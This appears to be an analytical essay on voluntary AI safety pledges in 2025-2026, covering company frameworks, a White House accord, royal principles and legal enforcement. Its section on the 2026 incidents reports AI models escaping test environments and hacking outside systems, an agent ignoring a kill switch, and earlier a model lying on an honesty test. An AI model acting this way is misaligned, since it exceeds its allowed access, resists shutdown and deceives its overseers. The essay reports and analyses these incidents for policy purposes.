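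The Midas Project, an advocacy group, tracks how companies apply these frameworks. Gallagher describes its accusations in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The clearest is against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which published its full framework in August 2025, six months late. The framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time on the test, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

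The other disputes are about how to interpret the pledges' wording. In February 2026 OpenAI released a model that it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. Critics said this rating required safeguards against the model pursuing aims of its own. OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. Google had promised new risk tests whenever an update brought "a material increase in performance". In February it also upgraded its Deep Think system, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for the model Google had already assessed. Google first said that the earlier assessment covered the upgrade, then that it had done further tests.

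No independent body could rule on these arguments before the models went on sale. The accusations come from a campaign group, but the companies mostly dispute what the rules meant rather than what happened.

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, published a broader assessment. Its seven outside reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Anthropic still got the highest overall grade of the nine companies, a C+. Several reviewers were already prominent critics of the industry, and the grades depend heavily on judgement. The finding about pauses is easier to check, because anyone can compare the old texts with the new ones.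 Zhu's comparison of successive frameworks also found that they had mostly weakened.

### Why did companies weaken their promises?

Competition is the reason companies give most openly for loosening their pledges. An Anthropic executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In April 2025, OpenAI had already reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

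Anthropic had serious rivals in 2023 too, and its first policy ruled out using their behaviour as an excuse. But pausing would have cost the company more by early 2026, when its annual revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion. Its models were also getting closer to thresholds that might require a pause. The company rewrote the policy before reaching the higher levels, as a pledger would if it expected keeping its word to become expensive.

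Companies also say that a policy written before a technology exists has to change as they learn more about the technology. Some revisions fit that account. In 2024 Anthropic stopped treating early signs of self-replication as an automatic trigger for its level 3 safeguards, because it had concluded that those abilities did not require such strict measures. The biologists who paused work on recombinant DNA made a similar argument in the late 1970s, when the dangers turned out to be much smaller than they had feared.

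Anthropic justified the 2026 rewrite on different grounds, arguing that pausing alone might not reduce the danger. It did not claim to have found that advanced models were safer than it had thought. Its argument could be true, but it was a judgement about rivals and governments that the company could have considered in 2023.

A company's judgement about risk is also difficult to separate from its interests. Karnofsky said the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. A strict pledge that a company enforces on itself can therefore distort the measurements it depends on. This is one of the better arguments for dropping the pledge, but it is an equally good argument for having someone outside the company do the measuring.

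Government pressure probably explains more of Google's change than of Anthropic's, since the armed forces were potential customers for what Google had renounced. On the day Anthropic released its rewrite, the US defence secretary gave the company until the end of the week to relax its limits on military use, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. But he wanted it to relax its restrictions on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and nobody was forcing it to drop its promise to pause. Anthropic kept both restrictions. The Pentagon later designated it a supply-chain risk, and the company was still fighting the designation in court in October 2026, according to The Next Web.

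Vague wording helps explain the disputes over IBM, OpenAI and the elections accord, but not what happened to Anthropic's pledge to pause, which was the most precisely worded of these promises. The company openly rewrote the text, without having to argue about what it meant. Precise wording made the retreat easy to see but did not prevent it. The 2021 donation pledges that named the politicians tended to last longer, but those pledges did not become more expensive every year, as Anthropic's did.

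### Where a promise changed what a company did

The best-documented example also comes from Anthropic, which activated its level 3 safeguards in May 2025. These include software that screens users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution, without being certain that its models had crossed the threshold that required them. It says it developed the screening to comply with the policy.

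That is Anthropic's own account, and the company might have built something similar anyway. Some competitors introduced comparable filters, perhaps because they were copying Anthropic or because everyone had recognised the same danger. In the same month, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders its level 3 security had to stop. Still, the explanation is plausible, because a written rule that a model could not launch without certain protections gave engineers a deadline, much as a yearly report made chief executives pay attention to safety at chemical plants.

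Anthropic called the cost of these safeguards reasonable. The promise seems to have worked while it required effort and some money, but the company withdrew it when it might have required a pause. The company's February 2026 list of the policy's successes includes stronger safeguards but no pause.

The goals that replaced the commitment are less demanding but easier to grade. One of Anthropic's goals was to build, by January 2027, an in-house method of finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters that worked at least as well as paying outsiders to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished in October 2026. The company judged its own result, and it can change a goal before the deadline, though it keeps a public record of the changes.

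Anthropic's policy may have had more influence outside the company. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and California and New York have since passed laws requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. The laws penalize breaches, by up to $1 million in California, but let developers decide most of what the frameworks contain. Shortly before California's law took effect, Anthropic published a separate document to comply with it instead of submitting its scaling policy. Gallagher describes that document as much thinner than the scaling policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them.

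## What have AI developers promised since the incidents of 2026, and what could hold them to it?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic later reported four cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Meta also disclosed a test in which a model had reached beyond its test environment. In September, OpenAI paused testing after an agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) failed to respond to a "kill switch", according to the Tom's Hardware article *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

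These incidents were closer to a warning than a catastrophe. The harm the companies disclosed was mainly unauthorised access to computers, which is far less serious than the deaths at Bhopal or Rana Plaza. But the incidents caused some of the alarm that a disaster would. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls them the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet. He also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. As in the earlier example of a fading penalty, promises made after a smaller shock should weaken sooner.

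### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six technology executives signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Jensen Huang signed for Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google and Greg Brockman, the company's president, for OpenAI. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

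The accord sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy the most capable models:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, particularly around cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models do not hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
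- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord's text is only 308 words long and uses "should" throughout, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion newsletter critical of the accord. But it ends more firmly, with the signatories writing that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", as quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. If a company were accused of falling short, both sides could find wording to support their case.

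Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The accord imposes no penalty and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance, as National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains. It also leaves open who counts as an independent auditor, what the auditor must test and whether anyone outside the company will see the results. The companies can choose and pay their own auditors. Such audits can still be honest, but clothing brands also paid for the inspections that failed to prevent Bangladesh's factory disasters.

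The signatories did not agree to give up any practice. A company could put all four layers in place and still train, test and release models as before. The sentence about hacking comes closest to ruling something out, but it concerns what the models do. A company with good controls could still fail to prevent a break-in, so a new break-in would not prove that the company had broken its promise.

### The December deadlines

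The accord originally had no dates, but on 3 December the six companies met the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force, and agreed on several. The table follows the White House statement as reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The last column is a judgement about what the public could learn.

| Deadline | Commitment | What outsiders could see |
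|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | That the team exists, but not how much power it has |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if the company gives it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | The roadmap itself |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Little, unless the company publishes them |
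| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | That the meeting took place, if the company says so |

The deadlines make the accord easier to judge, because it will be clear whether a company has an auditor on 1 January. But they are still voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Companies also have to hire their auditors a month before the standards for the controls are due. The promise about the board is the weakest of the five. CNA (2026) quotes the White House as saying only that the companies "will aim" to hold the meeting.

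None of these dates had passed by 6 December. Trump announced the task force on 4 October and gave it 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due around 1 February 2027, a day after the last deadline. The report would be a good place to record which companies had kept their promises, but its stated subject is much broader.

### The Dumfries House Principles

The day after the deadlines were announced, King Charles III hosted technology executives at Buckingham Palace for the launch of ten principles on AI. Work on the principles had begun in September at Dumfries House in Scotland. Participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and other organisations contributed, according to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). The foundation, a British charity that ran the confidential discussions,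 says the aim is not to prescribe a regulatory system.

Most of the principles are too general to check. One is that AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design", according to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). Others are more specific. Humans must make any decision to kill or convict someone, or to deny them care or liberty, and merely signing off on a machine's choice would not be enough.

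The closest thing to a renunciation concerns biological weapons, AI that copies itself without human help, and attacks on critical systems. But Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026) reports that the drafters said absolute limits on these would require international agreement. They left governments to negotiate the limits, and no company promised to observe them in the meantime.

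It is unclear who has made a promise. The BBC reported that the companies had agreed to the principles, but none has formally signed them, according to Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026), and there is no reporting requirement. Royal sources presented the companies' help with drafting and their attendance at the reception as signs of support. This makes it hard to hold a company to the principles, since it can praise them and later say that it never adopted a particular one.

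The principles may matter more for what governments do next. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants G20 leaders to ratify a global AI agreement at their Manchester summit in November 2027. G20 leaders adopted their trade pledge without giving anyone the power to enforce it, and they could do the same with an AI agreement.

### What developers stopped doing

Some developers held something back that autumn, mostly by their own choice rather than under a joint pledge. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September, the day before the White House meeting.

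Outsiders could see that the model did not go on sale, but they could not repeat the tests or check whether OpenAI used the model internally. The restraint also applied to only one model and was fairly brief, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It still went beyond what the accord requires, since a company can comply by having its controls audited and still release the model.

Anthropic suspended live internet access, which was directly linked to the incidents, for all its internal evaluations. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which the company published on 9 October, reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites. The suspension fits the definition of a moratorium better than anything in the accord does. But outsiders cannot inspect the company's test systems, and a lack of new complaints from website owners could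 mean either that the suspension is working or that nobody has noticed a breach.

The September calls to slow down were more ambitious but did not commit anyone to act. Amodei called for slower development of the most advanced models, and Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with him despite their frequent clashes. Each may have been willing to slow down only if the others did, which is the problem in the two-company game. A joint slowdown would also be hard to verify, because release dates are public but training runs usually are not.

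Opposition to slowing down was strong. Trump called the executives' concerns a "sick conspiracy", and Huang called them a "distraction", according to Tom's Hardware. Huang argued that each company is responsible for deploying its own models safely and that a coordinated pause was the wrong answer. Days later, he said that labs unable to make their models safe would have to be shut down, Freedom Bunker reports. These positions are compatible, but shutting down a lab depends on someone deciding that it has failed to make its models safe, and the accord doesn't assign that decision to anyone.

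The decisions to hold something back show that companies will sometimes accept a delay after an incident. They provide little evidence about whether a pledge can make companies accept one, because OpenAI and Anthropic acted without the accord, and the accord didn't require its signatories to delay in this way.

### How a voluntary promise can acquire legal force

American law punishes some false statements about a company's conduct even when the law does not require that conduct. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, can act against a business that misleads customers about something likely to affect their choices. A company may not have to hire an auditor, but if it tells customers it has an independent one, that must be true.

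The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim of this kind, but it can obtain an order, often lasting 20 years, and seek penalties if the company violates it. In 2011 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had broken its privacy promises. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion over charges that it had violated the resulting order.

On 30 September the FTC said it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. AI Central reports that the inquiry covers what the companies disclosed about the incidents and how they contained their models. Axios reported in October that the agency was using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices and had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

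This power is more useful against specific claims than vague ones. It would be hard to show that a company lied by signing a text about what companies "should" do. But if a company announces that it has hired an independent auditor, and the auditor doesn't exist or isn't independent, the FTC has a specific claim to investigate. The December deadlines could therefore matter legally once companies report that they have met them. The same law gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep its announcements vague.

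Andrew Ferguson has a part in both the investigation, as chair of the FTC, and the voluntary scheme, as a vice-chair of the task force that agreed the deadlines. He might use what he learns in one role to press companies in the other, or he might be reluctant to expose the failure of a scheme he helped to run. He is not naturally sympathetic to the companies, since he has described their safety campaign as a way to lock out competitors.

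Lawsuits could also hold developers to their promises. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI faces a class action under a California law against computer intrusion. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI is liable even if its models acted autonomously. The Los Angeles Times reported that California also sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

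These cases do not depend on OpenAI having broken a pledge, but the accord could affect later ones. In a negligence case, a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and industry practice is relevant evidence. If six leading companies have said that outside audits are "critical to ensuring a safe future", a developer without one would find it harder to argue that audits are unnecessary. A developer that had passed an audit could cite it in its defence.

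Antitrust law can also discourage restraint. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that such cooperation may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. An agreement on how to test models is probably easier to defend than an agreement to release fewer of them, so antitrust law may push companies towards conduct pledges rather than joint renunciations. Brazil's competition authority similarly treated soy traders' moratorium as a possible cartel.

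State laws turn some voluntary practices into legal duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the day after the accord's first deadline. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

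These duties apply whatever a company has said about the accord. Fines under the New York law reach $1 million for a first violation, which is tiny for a company like OpenAI, reportedly seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The reporting deadlines may matter more, because they limit how long a company can keep an incident secret. California also passed laws in October 2026 creating a process to validate AI auditors, which could eventually help determine who is qualified to do the work the accord describes.

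### The accord and the six conditions

The accord mostly fails the condition that a pledge should cover a narrow, named act. Its "robust" controls could mean almost anything, much as Responsible Care let chemical companies choose their own pollution targets. The December deadlines are better because hiring an auditor is a definite act, but a company can meet them even if its controls are poor.

*A visible breach.* Outsiders will be able to tell whether a company has announced an auditor and a roadmap, but they will find it much harder to tell whether the controls work, because companies need not publish their audits. In the game between two rivals, an inspector without power could still help by revealing a breach sooner. A confidential audit reveals a breach only to the company's own directors. That could still be useful if the directors had not been paying attention, which may have been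 true of chemical executives before they had to sign safety reports.

The signatories easily meet the condition that a pledge require only a small sacrifice. AI Central says every leading lab already has safety teams, outside evaluations and some board oversight. If so, the companies will probably do most of what they promised, but they would have done most of it anyway. The sacrifice becomes larger if an auditor finds a serious problem shortly before a profitable launch. Under the accord, the company should fix the problem but does not have to delay the launch.

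Developers may be more likely to keep a promise that also binds their rivals. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI compete directly and have all signed, but Microsoft, Amazon and Chinese developers have not. Their absence matters little while the promise is easy to keep, since a large company loses very little business by having a safety team. It would matter much more if the signatories agreed to slow down. Commenting on the September calls, Chinese state media argued that a global safety framework that excludes China is "not quite global".

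Nobody has a duty to penalise a company that ignores the accord. Customers can leave, though this may be expensive for businesses that have built their products around one model. The FTC and the courts can respond to deception or damage, but they might not act against a company that openly abandoned its audit. Nuclear operators had much more to fear from their insurers and regulator.

The accord partly meets the condition that a firmer rule follow the pledge. State laws already cover incident reports and published frameworks, and Illinois will add audits. The signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, but they set no date. Nobody in the federal government has a role like the one the National Institutes of Health had in 1975, when it adopted the biologists' rules the day after they agreed on them.

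On these ratings, the accord resembles Responsible Care more than it resembles the pledges that held back a weapon. Companies can probably comply without giving up much, and outsiders will struggle to see whether the companies have become safer. Unlike Responsible Care, the accord provided for outside auditors from the start, but they may achieve little if they check only management systems, as the chemical industry's later auditors did.

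### Does the accord replace a law or prepare one?

Supporters see the accord as a useful first step. Zuckerberg wrote that commitments from the leaders of every major American lab should give people more confidence, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" but says it leaves other questions unanswered. National Law Review says that a duty to have effective controls and test them may stay useful longer than a rule about exactly how to build a model.

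Critics object that the accord has no legal consequences. Senator Elizabeth Warren called it "a recipe for disaster". Alex Pascal, who directs a technology research centre at Harvard, argued that reducing AI's harms requires legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. AI Central points out that the signatories spent September asking for binding federal oversight, then signed an accord weaker than any of them had publicly demanded.

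The accord could plausibly forestall legislation, as critics charge, because Trump opposes new federal rules and can cite it as evidence that they are unnecessary. His adviser David Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". But in experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, voluntary programmes weakened support for regulation only when nearly every company had joined, and the accord does not cover the whole industry.

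It is harder to show that the accord has stopped any particular law. Duball reports that Congress was already deadlocked in September, and that House Speaker Mike Johnson said advances in the technology had made an earlier congressional report's proposals obsolete. California passed its auditor laws within weeks of the signing. By early December, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate the most capable models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), but none had become law.

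Some evidence also supports the opposite view, that the accord prepares the way for legislation. Crowell & Moring notes that one of the three proposals, the FRONTIER Act, shares many of the accord's principles, including outside evaluation. The companies have publicly accepted those principles, so it would be awkward for them to argue later that audits are unworkable. If the auditors' first reports expose gaps, and legislators are allowed to see those reports, they could write rules to close the gaps.

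AI Central sees a danger in that outcome too. The largest companies already have the teams and committees that the accord describes, so a law based on it would cost them little while burdening smaller competitors. That concern is reasonable, but it depends on whom the law covers. New York's revenue threshold spares small developers, and a federal law could do the same.

A federal law could also limit what states may require. In June 2026 one leading AI developer proposed copying the main provisions of the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and pre-empting state laws, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). This would extend those duties across the country but prevent states from strengthening them after another incident. None of the three proposals before Congress in early December would override stronger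 state laws.
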